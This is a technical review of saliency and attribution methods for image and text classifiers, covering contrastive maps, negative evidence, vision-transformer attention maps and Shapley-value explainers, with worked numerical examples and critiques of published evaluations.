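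The example identifies a real problem, but DiffCAM's solution leaves out the classifier's last layer, so no logit appears in its formula. If cats and dogs differ in a feature that the last layer ignores, DiffCAM can still mark it, and scrambling the last layer's weights leaves the map unchanged. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that the method passes a check in which they randomise a trained network's weights, but that check can only show that the map depends on the earlier layers. A better fix for the student would keep the classifier's weights and multiply them by the difference from the passing group. Writing would then get almost nothing, because its difference is near zero.

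The evaluation of "why not" maps used bird photographs with labelled body parts and counted the parts that differ between two species as the right answer. When the rival species was similar, DiffCAM had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.17, compared with 0.60 and 0.17 for the best earlier methods. When the rival was random, its recall was 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the best of the others. These gains are small, and the labels describe how the birds differ rather than which parts of the image the network uses.

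### Text

The last layer of most text classifiers is linear too, so the same subtraction works. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply it to the network's internal representation of the text. Let $h$ be the list of features that reaches the last layer and $u = w_a - w_b$ the difference between the weights of two labels. They project $h$ onto $u$:

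$$h_u = \frac{u^T h}{u^T u}\,u$$

The projection leaves the gap between the two logits unchanged and discards everything in $h$ that doesn't affect that gap. Someone can test whether a phrase matters for choosing $a$ over $b$ by deleting it, running the network again and checking whether the projection changes.

For example, if each of the three patches is a feature with the value 1, then $u$ for dog and cat is (2, 0, 0), and the projection is (1, 0, 0). Deleting the body leaves the projection unchanged, while deleting the head reduces it to zero. The researchers used the method on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and guessing a person's profession from a short biography. They removed single words or phrases in some analyses and whole concepts in others.

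A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Explaining one word's logit mixes the reasons for its grammar, tense and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) therefore explains the difference between two words' logits. If the model prefers "are" to "is", the explanation should highlight the words that make the subject plural, since the other words support both verbs about equally.

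They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, where a linguist can name the word that settles the choice. Contrastive maps picked out that word better than ordinary maps did. People who saw the contrastive maps also got better at predicting which of two words the model would choose. The second result is stronger evidence about the model, because even a perfect explanation should fail the first test if the model gets the grammar right for the wrong reason.

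### Pictures of what would have to change

A contrastive map marks where the evidence lies but doesn't show what would have made the classifier choose differently. A map that marks the dog's head, for example, doesn't show whether the ears, the snout or the colour of the fur was decisive. A *counterfactual image* is a changed version of the photograph that the classifier assigns to the other class, and the difference between the two pictures can show what changed the decision. The baselines in *GANMEX* are images of this kind. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turns such a change into a map for "why P rather than Q?". Its users felt more confident with it than with standard maps, but their confidence isn't evidence that the maps were faithful.

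The smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's decision is often too faint for people to see, so methods have to keep the altered image realistic. Li, Zhao and colleagues object that the results often still lie outside the range of natural images, which limits their use by experts.

*Looking in the Mirror* (2025) makes the change among the network's features instead of the pixels. It treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror, reflects the photograph's features in it, and trains a second network to turn features back into pictures. With a linear last layer, $u$ as before and $\beta$ for the difference between the two classes' constants, the reflection of a feature list $z$ is

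$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{u^T z+\beta}{u^T u}\,u$$

This exactly reverses the gap between the two logits. Stopping at intermediate points gives a series of pictures in which the photograph gradually turns from one class into the other.

In the three-patch classifier, reflecting (1, 1, 1) in the boundary between dog and cat changes the head from 1 to −1 and leaves the other two patches unchanged. The dog logit falls from 5 to −1 and the cat logit from 3 to 1, so cat now leads dog by 2, as intended. But the car logit rises from −1 to 1 and ties with cat. A reflection guarantees only that one of the two chosen classes overtakes the other, so the classifier must still be run on the new picture to check the remaining classes.

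A picture that the classifier calls a cat may still contain changes that did not affect the classification, because the network that generated it can alter details the classifier ignores. Restoring each changed part in turn and measuring the gap between the dog and cat logits would show which changes mattered.

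## How can a map show evidence against a class?

Subtracting one class's map from another's produces negative numbers, such as the −2 for the head in the map of cat against dog. Many methods also produce negative scores in the map of a single class. The meaning of these scores depends on the method, so they are not necessarily the reasons the class lost. Many methods discard them before displaying the map.

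### What a negative score means

*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) makes the strongest claim about negative values, which is that removing a pixel with a negative value raises the probability of the class. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, make a weaker claim about the negative scores of their method, BiCAM. These scores mark directions in which a tiny change would lower the class's score, but they do not show what would happen if part of the image were removed.

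The two readings can conflict. Suppose a patch contributes $4x - 3x^2$ to the logit, where $x$ is the patch's strength, equal to 1 in the photograph and 0 with the patch removed. At $x = 1$ the slope is −2, so a gradient method gives the patch a negative score. But removing the patch lowers the logit by 1, so its presence supports the class.

Even a score that correctly predicts the effect of removing a patch doesn't show that the patch decided the outcome. In the three-patch photograph, the head contributes −1 to the car logit. Removing it raises that logit from −1 to 0, but the dog and cat logits are then both 2, so the classifier still wouldn't choose car.

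A negative score can also come from the input itself. *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI* (2022) analyses a method that multiplies each input component by a weight, so a negative component naturally gets a negative score. The paper therefore warns against concluding that such a component counts against the prediction.

Zero is also an unreliable reference point. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small networks on logic problems in which some inputs did not affect the answer. Many methods gave those inputs scores above zero. The researchers also tried leaving the negative scores from 14 methods unchanged, setting them to zero and taking their absolute values. For each method, they chose the option that least often ranked a necessary input below an irrelevant one. Absolute values worked best for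 integrated gradients, and setting negative scores to zero worked best for DeepLIFT. So a negative score from integrated gradients often belonged to an input that mattered, but this test can't show whether the minus sign was right, because it doesn't measure the direction of an input's effect.

A more direct test is to remove the parts with negative scores. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) did this gradually on ImageNet, and the classifier's confidence in its top class rose. This is evidence that those parts lowered the class's probability, but it doesn't establish that they lowered its logit, since removing evidence for a rival class also raises the probability, even if the class's logit stays the same.

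### How the sign gets lost

Maps most often lose negative evidence because the method clips negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does with its final ReLU. AG-CAM, the method for explaining transformers in *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024), clips even earlier. Each transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and AG-CAM sets negative gradients to zero in each head before adding up the results. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a patch's score and another contributes −3. The total is −1, so clipping at the end would leave the patch blank. Clipping each head first gives 2, so the map shows the patch as support for the class even though it counts against the class on balance.

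Taking absolute values, as the original saliency maps do, turns the car map (−1, −1, 1) into (1, 1, 1), which hides that only the grass supports "car".

Some classifiers themselves discard negative evidence. *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification* (2022) describes networks that compute a class's score from only the regions with the highest activations. Regions with low activations don't contribute to the score, so a faithful map for such a network should not show them as evidence against the class.

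Rescaling is harder to notice. Software often stretches a map to the range from 0 to 1 before displaying or testing it:

$$\tilde{R}_i = \frac{R_i - \min_k R_k}{\max_k R_k - \min_k R_k}$$

Rescaling each map to the range 0 to 1 keeps the order of the scores but moves zero to a different place in every map. The map for cat minus dog, (−2, 0, 0), becomes (0, 1, 1). The body and the grass now look like the strongest evidence for cat, although neither favours cat over dog. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead gives (−1, 0, 0), which keeps zero in place.

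Tests that turn a rescaled map into a region usually keep everything above 0.5, which corresponds to the midpoint between the lowest and highest original scores. If those scores are −4 and 2, the midpoint is −1. The region "supporting" the class then includes every neutral patch and some patches that count against the class.

### Inside a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted the transformer from text to images by cutting an image into square patches and treating each patch like a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a *token*, which is a list of 768 numbers in the Base model, and adds information about the patch's position. To these patch tokens it adds a class token, which starts out the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any part of the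 picture. The last layer computes the logits from the class token.

In each layer, the tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes a *query* $q$ from the class token, and a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$ from each token $i$. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

$$s_i = \frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

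Here $d$ is the length of a key, and $o$ is the information that the class token collects in that layer. The Base model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own queries, keys and values.

The patches also exchange information with each other, so by the later layers the token for a patch of sky may contain information about the elephant below it. A map built from late tokens therefore corresponds only approximately to locations in the image.

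### CDAM

The attention weights $a_i$ are the same for every class and never negative. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, introduced CDAM to make attention maps depend on the class. It runs the image through the network, takes the tokens $T_i$ that enter the last attention layer, and passes the logit of the explained class back to that point. The score of patch $i$ is

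$$R_i^c = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where $j$ runs over the numbers in the token. The method doesn't clip anything, so a patch can get a negative score, which the paper treats as counter-evidence. If the logit were a linear function of the tokens, the score would be the patch's exact contribution.

Brocki and colleagues describe CDAM as attention scaled by relevance to the class. With $g$ for the gradient of the logit with respect to $o$, and a single attention head, their simplified formula is

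$$R_i^c \approx a_i\,(v_i\cdot g)$$

This leaves out the fact that changing a token also changes how much attention it gets. They had noticed that patches with no attention also had a CDAM score of zero, and inferred that the other terms must vanish, but they had no theoretical argument for it. The softmax offers another explanation. Without constant terms in the keys and values, the full formula for one head is

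$$R_i^c = a_i\Bigl[v_i\cdot g + s_i\,(v_i-o)\cdot g\Bigr]$$

The expression is proportional to $a_i$, so a patch with no attention gets a score of zero even if the second term is not negligible for other patches. The second term can also reverse the sign of a patch's score. If $v_i\cdot g = 1$, $o\cdot g = 2$ and $s_i = 2$, the bracket is −1. The patch's content supports the class, but the patch gets a negative score because strengthening it would draw attention away from patches that support the class more.

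Brocki and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each containing several objects, to test whether CDAM distinguishes classes. They blurred pixels once from most to least important and once from least to most important, while tracking the logit of one class. The removal score is the area between the two curves. They repeated the test with the map for a different class in the same photograph. The table's last column is the first score minus the drop they report for switching maps.

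| Method | Map for the tracked class | Map for the other class |
|---|---|---|
| CDAM | 632 | −107 |
| CDAM averaged over noisy tokens | 827 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 574 | 34 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | 643 | 350 |
| Attention map | 393 | 393 |

CDAM's negative result means the map for the other class ranked the pixels partly in reverse. Brocki and colleagues think this is probably because evidence for one class is counter-evidence for the other. But a map without negative scores could produce the same result by marking only the other object. Removing that object first might hardly affect the tracked logit, while removing everything else first would quickly remove the evidence for the tracked class. The test is good evidence that CDAM separates objects, but it doesn't show that CDAM's negative scores are correct.

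CDAM did less well on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, with a removal score of 623. The plain attention map scored 771 and relevance propagation 957. Distinguishing between classes is less useful when most photographs show one main object.

### BiCAM

BiCAM extends a similar calculation over many layers. For each layer $l$ and head $h$, it takes the gradient $g_h^{(l)}$ of the explained class's logit with respect to the information that the class token collects. It multiplies this gradient by each patch's value and weights the result by attention. Adding up the heads and layers gives the map:

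$$M_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\alpha_{h,i}^{(l)}\,\bigl(v_{h,i}^{(l)}\cdot g_h^{(l)}\bigr)$$

Su and Luo use the last two thirds of the layers, so 8 of the 12 in the Base model, because earlier research found that information about the class is concentrated there. They also divide the raw attention scores by a *temperature* of 2 before the softmax. The resulting weights $\alpha$ are more even than those the network used. Nothing is clipped at any stage, and the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass. (They also use the balance of positive and negative values to detect attacks.)

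With only the last layer and a temperature of 1, this is the simplified CDAM formula, summed over the heads. CDAM and integrated gradients both produce signed maps, so Su and Luo are wrong to say that existing methods produce only positive attributions and that BiCAM's negative maps therefore have no direct counterpart. They cite CDAM and criticise it for using only the final block, but leave it out of their experiments.

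The closest comparison with CDAM in the BiCAM study is a test of BiCAM on its last layer alone. On VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, this lowered the removal score from 0.463 to 0.350, which suggests that the extra layers help. However, the last-layer version differs from CDAM because it used softened attention weights and a different network from the one in the CDAM study.

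### What removal shows about the negative scores

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with AG-CAM and two other methods by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time. They used two-class scenes from VOC and from COCO, another collection of photographs with labelled objects. Their removal score is again the area between the two curves.

| Images | Method | Least important first | Most important first | Removal score |
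|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| ImageNet | BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |
| VOC | AG-CAM | 0.928 | 0.501 | 0.427 |
| VOC | BiCAM | 0.931 | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| COCO | AG-CAM | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.414 |
| COCO | BiCAM | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.441 |

BiCAM has the best removal score on all three collections, and Su and Luo report that its lead over every other method is statistically significant. But the removal score combines two tests, one that removes the most important patches first and one that removes the least important first. The second test removes BiCAM's negative patches first, so any benefit from ranking them correctly should appear mainly in that column. That column accounts for all of BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM on ImageNet. On VOC and COCO, it accounts for only about 0.003 of the lead, and the rest comes from the patches with the highest scores.

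This is surprising, since evidence against a class should matter most when the image contains a competing object. The measure may partly explain the result. Su and Luo describe their curves as showing accuracy, and removing evidence against a class can't raise accuracy when the network is already right. A curve of the logit would show whether the negative patches had been lowering it.

### Matching the outline of an object

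The other main test measures how much each map overlaps the labelled object. It rescales the map to the range 0 to 1, keeps the part above 0.5, and divides the area that part shares with the object by the area that either covers.

On ImageNet, BiCAM's overlap was 0.542, against 0.521 for AG-CAM. BiCAM covered 93% of the object area, but only 59% of the region it marked belonged to an object, against 83% for AG-CAM. Su and Luo attribute the broader coverage to keeping the signs. The rescaling could also produce this pattern, because a few strongly negative patches would push the midpoint below zero and bring neutral background into the marked region.

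The positive and negative parts of the map were tested separately on VOC and COCO. The positive part should match the object of the queried class, and the negative part should match the other objects in the image.

| Images | AG-CAM, queried object | BiCAM positive, queried object | BiCAM negative, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.259 |
| COCO | 0.281 | 0.297 | 0.114 |

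Su and Luo say that the negative maps are competitive with the older methods and appear to capture competing regions instead of random noise. But they don't report a score for random regions, and 0.114 on COCO is lower than the overlap of any older method with the queried object. They say the result is weaker because networks represent target objects better than background or other objects. However, the zebra is the "other object" only when someone asks about the elephant. Unless the queried objects were systematically more prominent, an object should be represented equally well whether or not it is the one being queried.

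Their tests of BiCAM's settings on VOC show that matching an outline and predicting the effect of removal are different goals.

| Layers used | Temperature | Overlap with queried object | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 8 | 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 8 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| Last 8 | 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

BiCAM uses eight layers and a temperature of 2, which gave the best overlap. Using all the layers or a higher temperature gave a better removal score, which is the paper's own measure of faithfulness. The overlap is also very sensitive to these settings, which seem to have been chosen on the same dataset that supplied the result. This makes BiCAM's lead of only 0.014 over AG-CAM on VOC unconvincing.

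### Should the evidence lie on the rival object?

BiCAM's most striking pictures show an elephant and a zebra. When the queried class is "tusker", the elephant is red and the zebra blue, and the colours switch when the class is "zebra". A correct map of a logit need not look like this. Suppose the elephant adds 4 to the "tusker" logit and nothing to the "zebra" logit, while the zebra adds 4 to the "zebra" logit and nothing to the "tusker" logit. The exact map for the "tusker" logit is then 4 on the elephant and 0 on the zebra. The zebra lowers only the probability of "tusker", through the softmax. BiCAM explains the logit, so colouring the zebra blue would be wrong for this network.

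A real transformer may still lower the elephant logit when a zebra is present, even if it never learned that zebras are evidence against elephants. The class token's attention weights add up to one, so attention to the zebra leaves less for the elephant. The network also rescales the class token's numbers to a standard size before computing the logits, so strong zebra features can shrink the elephant features.

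The method in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) can't show negative evidence, but the paper suggests that positive evidence for other classes might serve instead. This fails when classes share evidence. In the three-patch photograph, the body is the strongest evidence for cat, so this approach would mark it as evidence against dog, even though the body adds 2 to the dog logit.

Evidence against a class can also lie on the object of that class, as with the part of the kite that counted more towards a rival class. In one experiment with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute scores and retrained the network. It was less accurate than after random removal, whereas removing the pixels with the highest signed scores, as in ROAR, had left it more accurate. The pixels with strongly negative scores had therefore carried useful information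 about the correct class.

Brocki and colleagues used a version of CDAM that explains similarity to a group of example images instead of a logit. It marked part of an elephant's trunk as evidence against "African elephant" and for "zebra". They speculate that the network confused the trunk's wrinkles with stripes. If so, the map revealed a real quirk of the network, but it would score lower on an outline test because it put negative evidence on the elephant.

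Negative evidence in the background can be correct. A network might have learned that open sea makes "zebra" less likely, and a faithful map would then mark the sea as evidence against that class. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) criticises contrastive methods for spreading positive or negative relevance into the background and other unrelated areas. That criticism is fair if the network ignores those areas.

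An outline can't distinguish these cases. A better test would hide only the patches with negative scores and record the logits of both the queried class and its rival. If the elephant logit rises when the zebra is hidden, the zebra was lowering it. If only the zebra logit falls, the blue region was evidence for "zebra" but not against "elephant".

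## How can evidence for every class be estimated by hiding parts of the input?

Hiding part of a photograph and running the classifier again can produce a map as well as test an existing one. Each run gives a score for every class, so the same runs can produce a map for each class, including those the classifier did not predict.

The simplest method of this kind, *leave-one-out*, hides one patch at a time. It misses evidence that matters only when other patches are hidden too. In the three-patch photograph, hiding the body lowers the cat probability by only 0.005, because the head favours dog so strongly that the body makes little difference.

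### The Shapley value of a patch

The *Shapley value* averages a patch's effect over every combination of the other patches. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a group's profit fairly among its members. Let $v_c(T)$ be the output for class $c$ when only the patches in the set $T$ are visible. With $N$ patches, the Shapley value of patch $i$ for class $c$ is

$$\phi_i^c=\sum_{T\not\ni i}\frac{|T|!\,(N-|T|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl(v_c(T\cup\{i\})-v_c(T)\bigr)$$

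The sum runs over every set $T$ that leaves out patch $i$, and the fraction gives each size of set the same total weight. For the body and the cat probability, the sum covers four sets.

| Already visible | Cat probability without the body | With the body | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.488 | 0.155 | 1/3 |
| Head | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 1/6 |
| Grass | 0.212 | 0.468 | 0.256 | 1/6 |
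| Head and grass | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 0.096, so the body counts as evidence for cat after all. The same calculation gives −0.266 for the head and −0.044 for the grass. The grass has a negative value because it raises the car logit, which lowers the cat probability. The three values add up to −0.214, the difference between the cat probability on the full photograph (0.119) and on a blank one (0.333), and Shapley values always add up to this difference. If the explained output were the logit, each patch would have the same effect whatever else was visible, and the Shapley values would be 1, 2 and 0, the contributions in the original table.

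Because the class probabilities add up to one, a patch's Shapley values add up to zero across all classes. A patch that is strong evidence for dog therefore counts against the other classes on average.

Three patches have only 8 combinations, but the 196 patches that a vision transformer usually uses have about $10^{59}$. *KernelSHAP*, a standard approximation, runs the classifier on a random sample of combinations. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022), it still took 300,000 to 1.2 million runs, or 30 minutes to 2 hours, for the values to settle for a single image.

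### Training a network to estimate the values

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) avoids repeating this work for every image by training a second network, the *explainer*, to estimate the Shapley values in one pass. *ViT Shapley* (Covert, Kim and Lee) adapts the idea to vision transformers.

The method hides patches by attention masking, as in the breast MRI study. With $s_i$ for the raw attention score of patch $i$, and $m_i$ equal to 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, each attention layer uses the weights

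$$a_i=\frac{m_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_k m_k\,e^{s_k}}$$

A hidden patch gets no attention in any layer, so the output is the same as if the network had received only the visible patches. But a network trained on whole images gives unreliable predictions when many patches are missing. Covert and colleagues found that most ways of hiding patches worked well until about a quarter of the image was hidden, and then got worse.

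They therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier, called the *surrogate*, on randomly masked images. Its training target is the original classifier's prediction for the full image. If $f$ is the original and $x_T$ the visible part of image $x$, the best possible surrogate gives

$$g(x_T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid x_T\bigr]$$

which is the original's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches. The surrogate's probabilities supply the values $v_c(T)$.

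The explainer then learns numbers $\hat\phi_i^c$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_c(T)-v_c(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in T}\hat\phi_i^c\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where the average runs over training images, classes and random sets of patches. The loss is small if adding up the values of the visible patches predicts how far the surrogate's output has moved from its output on a blank image. Training draws sets of size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(N-k))$, so with 196 patches it draws single patches about 49 times as often as sets of 98. With exactly these probabilities, the numbers that minimise the loss are the Shapley values, provided that they have the correct sum. The explainer can therefore learn from masked predictions without anyone computing a true Shapley value.

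ViT Shapley enforces the correct sum by adding the same amount to every patch. Suppose the explainer's raw output for cat is −0.2 for the head, 0.1 for the body and 0 for the grass. These add up to −0.1 instead of −0.214, so the method subtracts 0.038 from each and gets −0.238, 0.062 and −0.038. According to *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), FastSHAP either does the same or includes a penalty for a wrong sum in its loss.

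Covert and colleagues also prove a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert_2\le\sqrt{2H_{N-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would achieve, and $H_{N-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}$. For 196 patches, $2H_{N-1}$ is about 11.7. The bound guarantees that the error disappears as the loss approaches its minimum, but we can't use it to tell how large the error is for a given explainer because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown. A more useful check compared the estimates with KernelSHAP on 100 photographs. The correlation was nearly 0.8 for the target class and averaged nearly 0.7 for the other classes.

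The explainer is itself a vision transformer, and its last layers output one number per patch for each class. It produced an image's maps for all ten classes in 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for relevance propagation and 8.2 seconds for RISE. RISE gives each patch the average score over random masks that leave that patch visible.

### Scores for the true class and for the others

Covert and colleagues report separate scores for non-target classes, which is unusual. They used three image datasets: ImageNette, with ten ImageNet classes; Pets, with 37 breeds of cat and dog; and MURA, with X-rays of bones and joints labelled normal or abnormal. For ImageNette and Pets, the non-target scores are averages over all classes except the true one. For MURA, they are for the class "abnormal" on X-rays that the network predicted to be normal. The table gives results for the Base-size transformer.

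| Images and explained class | Insertion, random | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, ViT Shapley | Deletion, random | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, ViT Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, true class | 0.951 | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.860 | 0.691 |
| ImageNette, other classes | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Pets, true class | 0.848 | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.845 | 0.505 | 0.388 |
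| Pets, other classes | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MURA, predicted "abnormal" | 0.849 | 0.957 | 0.971 | 0.847 | 0.573 | 0.307 |
| MURA, unpredicted "abnormal" | 0.169 | 0.406 | 0.580 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.039 |

For the non-target classes, the deletion scores on ImageNette and Pets are all close to zero, so insertion is the informative test. ViT Shapley's insertion score on ImageNette is four times that of RISE, the next best method, so ViT Shapley must have found patches that raise the normally very low probability of a non-target class.

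Relevance propagation scored 0.022 on deletion for ImageNette's non-target classes, which is worse than deleting parts of the image in a random order. This would be expected if its maps for those classes still marked the main object.

MURA is an easier test of class sensitivity because it has only two classes. Each patch's value for "abnormal" is the negative of its value for "normal", so an explainer needs to learn only one map.

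The tests also favour ViT Shapley somewhat, because they used the same surrogate that its explainer was trained to explain and hid patches in the same way. RISE and leave-one-out instead made their maps by setting pixels to zero. Covert and colleagues partly addressed this by training a separate network on masked images and measuring its accuracy as they removed patches. ViT Shapley still did best, but accuracy concerns only the true class.

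ViT Shapley's estimates for non-target classes could also be improved. On the 100 photographs for which Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence, KernelSHAP's insertion score for these classes was 0.158, well above ViT Shapley's 0.093.

### Why the correlation changes sign

Covert and colleagues also measured the faithfulness correlation, which compares the total score of a removed set of patches with the resulting drop in probability. They drew sets of every size. The results for the Small transformer on ImageNette look dramatic.

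| Method | True class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.770 | −0.740 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.793 | −0.753 |
| RISE | 0.787 | −0.755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.541 | 0.384 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.801 | 0.747 |

Most of the methods score almost the same for the true class. Removing more patches usually lowers the probability of the true class, whichever patches are removed. If a map has no negative scores, removing more patches also raises the total score removed. The drop in probability and the total score removed then rise together, even if the map is useless. In the three-patch photograph, a map that gives every patch a score of 1 has a correlation of 0.78 for dog. Attention rollout, whose formula doesn't depend on the class, got 0.787 on ImageNette.

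A map that ignores the class must do badly on the other classes because any probability dog loses goes to them. If the dog map is used to explain cat, removing the highest-scoring patches tends to raise the cat probability, which should fall if the map explained cat. Averaged over ImageNette's nine other classes, the change in probability is exactly −1/9 of the change for the true class, so the map's correlation with this average is the exact negative of its correlation for the true class. The reported scores average the correlations instead of the probabilities, but the result is similar. Relevance propagation scores 0.793 for the true class and −0.753 for the others. In the three-patch photograph, the map of ones scores 0.78 for dog and −0.55 for cat.

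But a negative correlation doesn't prove that a method ignores the class. RISE computes a separate map for each class and still scored −0.755, because an average of probabilities is never negative. If each patch is visible in half of the masks, its RISE score is

$$\text{RISE}_i^c=\bar v_c+\tfrac12\bigl(\bar v_c^{\,\text{with } i}-\bar v_c^{\,\text{without } i}\bigr)$$

where $\bar v_c$ is the average output over all masks, and the other two averages are over the masks with and without patch $i$. Only the bracket depends on the patch. In the three-patch photograph, the RISE scores for cat are 0.117 for the head, 0.299 for the body and 0.228 for the grass. Subtracting the overall average of 0.246 leaves −0.129, 0.052 and −0.018, which have the same signs as the Shapley values. The order of the patches is unchanged, but the faithfulness correlation goes from −0.37 to 0.94.

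ViT Shapley's positive correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A non-target class usually has a lower probability on the full image than on a blank one, so the constraint on the sum makes its scores negative on average. Reversing the sign of every RISE score would change its correlation from −0.755 to 0.755, which is better than ViT Shapley's 0.747, but would rank the patches in the wrong order.

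When all the removed sets have the same size, adding a constant to every patch's score doesn't change the correlation. Covert and colleagues found that RISE and leave-one-out came closer to ViT Shapley on this version of the test for non-target classes. The insertion scores are better evidence for ViT Shapley's maps because they depend only on the order of the patches. Its correlation of 0.642 for the unpredicted class on MURA is also better evidence, since no baseline would have exceeded 0.480 there even with its signs reversed.

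### Learning a distribution over classes

ViT Shapley's squared error treats the probability of each class as a separate number. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, argue that this is a poor way to learn probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to one. Their explainer learns two lists of numbers for each patch, with one entry per class. The list $\phi_i^+$ applies when patch $i$ is visible and $\phi_i^-$ when it is hidden. Adding up the appropriate lists and applying a softmax gives an estimate of the classifier's whole output on a masked image:

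$$u(T)=\text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i^{+}+\sum_{i\notin T}\phi_i^{-}\Bigr)$$

Training brings $u(T)$ closer to the classifier's probabilities by minimising the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The map for a class consists of the differences $\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-$.

This loss should be better for unlikely classes. For small errors $\delta_c$ in the probabilities $P_c$, the divergence is about $\tfrac18\sum_c\delta_c^2/P_c$. An error of a given size therefore counts about a thousand times as much for a class with a probability of 0.001 as for one with a probability close to 1, whereas ViT Shapley's loss counts the two errors equally.

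The softmax creates a different problem because it ignores any amount added equally to every class's score. Training therefore fixes only the difference between two classes' maps. A single Salvage map for cat can't establish whether the body supports cat, but the cat map minus the dog map can show what distinguishes cat from dog. This problem doesn't arise on MURA, where a single sigmoid output replaces the softmax.

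Salvage also changes which masks the explainer learns from. Random masks often leave the classifier almost certain of the target class, or hide so much that it nearly always rules that class out. Either way, the explainer gets few examples of the opposite outcome. Naouar and colleagues therefore choose patches using the explainer's current scores for the target class. If three patches score 0, 1 and 3, the chances of choosing them first are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Half of the masks favour high-scoring patches and half favour low-scoring ones. This balances the examples for the target class. Other classes may benefit too, since they often gain probability when the main object is hidden, but the procedure does not choose masks to find evidence for them.

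The main test removed patches in both directions. Its score is the difference between the areas under the two curves, in percentage points, and a higher score is better.

| Images | RISE | ViT Shapley | Salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 22.9 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| Pets | 63.7 | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| MURA | 56.5 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| White blood cells | 20.7 | 57.4 | 69.7 |

Salvage's lead over ViT Shapley was mostly in the test that removes the most important patches first. On ImageNette, the area for this test was 47.1 for Salvage and 58.4 for ViT Shapley (lower is better), while the two methods had almost the same area when the least important patches were removed first. When Naouar and colleagues tested the two changes separately, learning a distribution helped on three of the four collections and hurt slightly on MURA. The new way of choosing masks clearly helped on ImageNette and MURA but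 made little difference on the other two.

Naouar and colleagues report no separate scores for non-target classes. Their only evidence about unpredicted classes is a figure of four ImageNette photographs that Salvage misclassified when they used it as a classifier. In one, it predicted "church" from a monument, while the map for the correct label marked the parachute. These maps look sensible, but nobody tested them by removing patches. Each photograph also contained the labelled object, so the maps don't show how Salvage explains a class that is absent from the image.

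### Using the explainer as the classifier

Salvage's explainer can also replace the original classifier, because the softmax of $\sum_i\phi_i^+$ estimates that classifier's output when every patch is visible. This replacement lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 98.9% on ImageNette and from 95.9% to 93.6% on Pets. Accuracy on the white blood cells stayed at 99.75%.

The final sum is simple, but a deep network computes each patch's numbers from the whole photograph, so a high score on the grass could depend on the dog's head. Naouar and colleagues therefore overstate the method's transparency when they describe the result as fully transparent.

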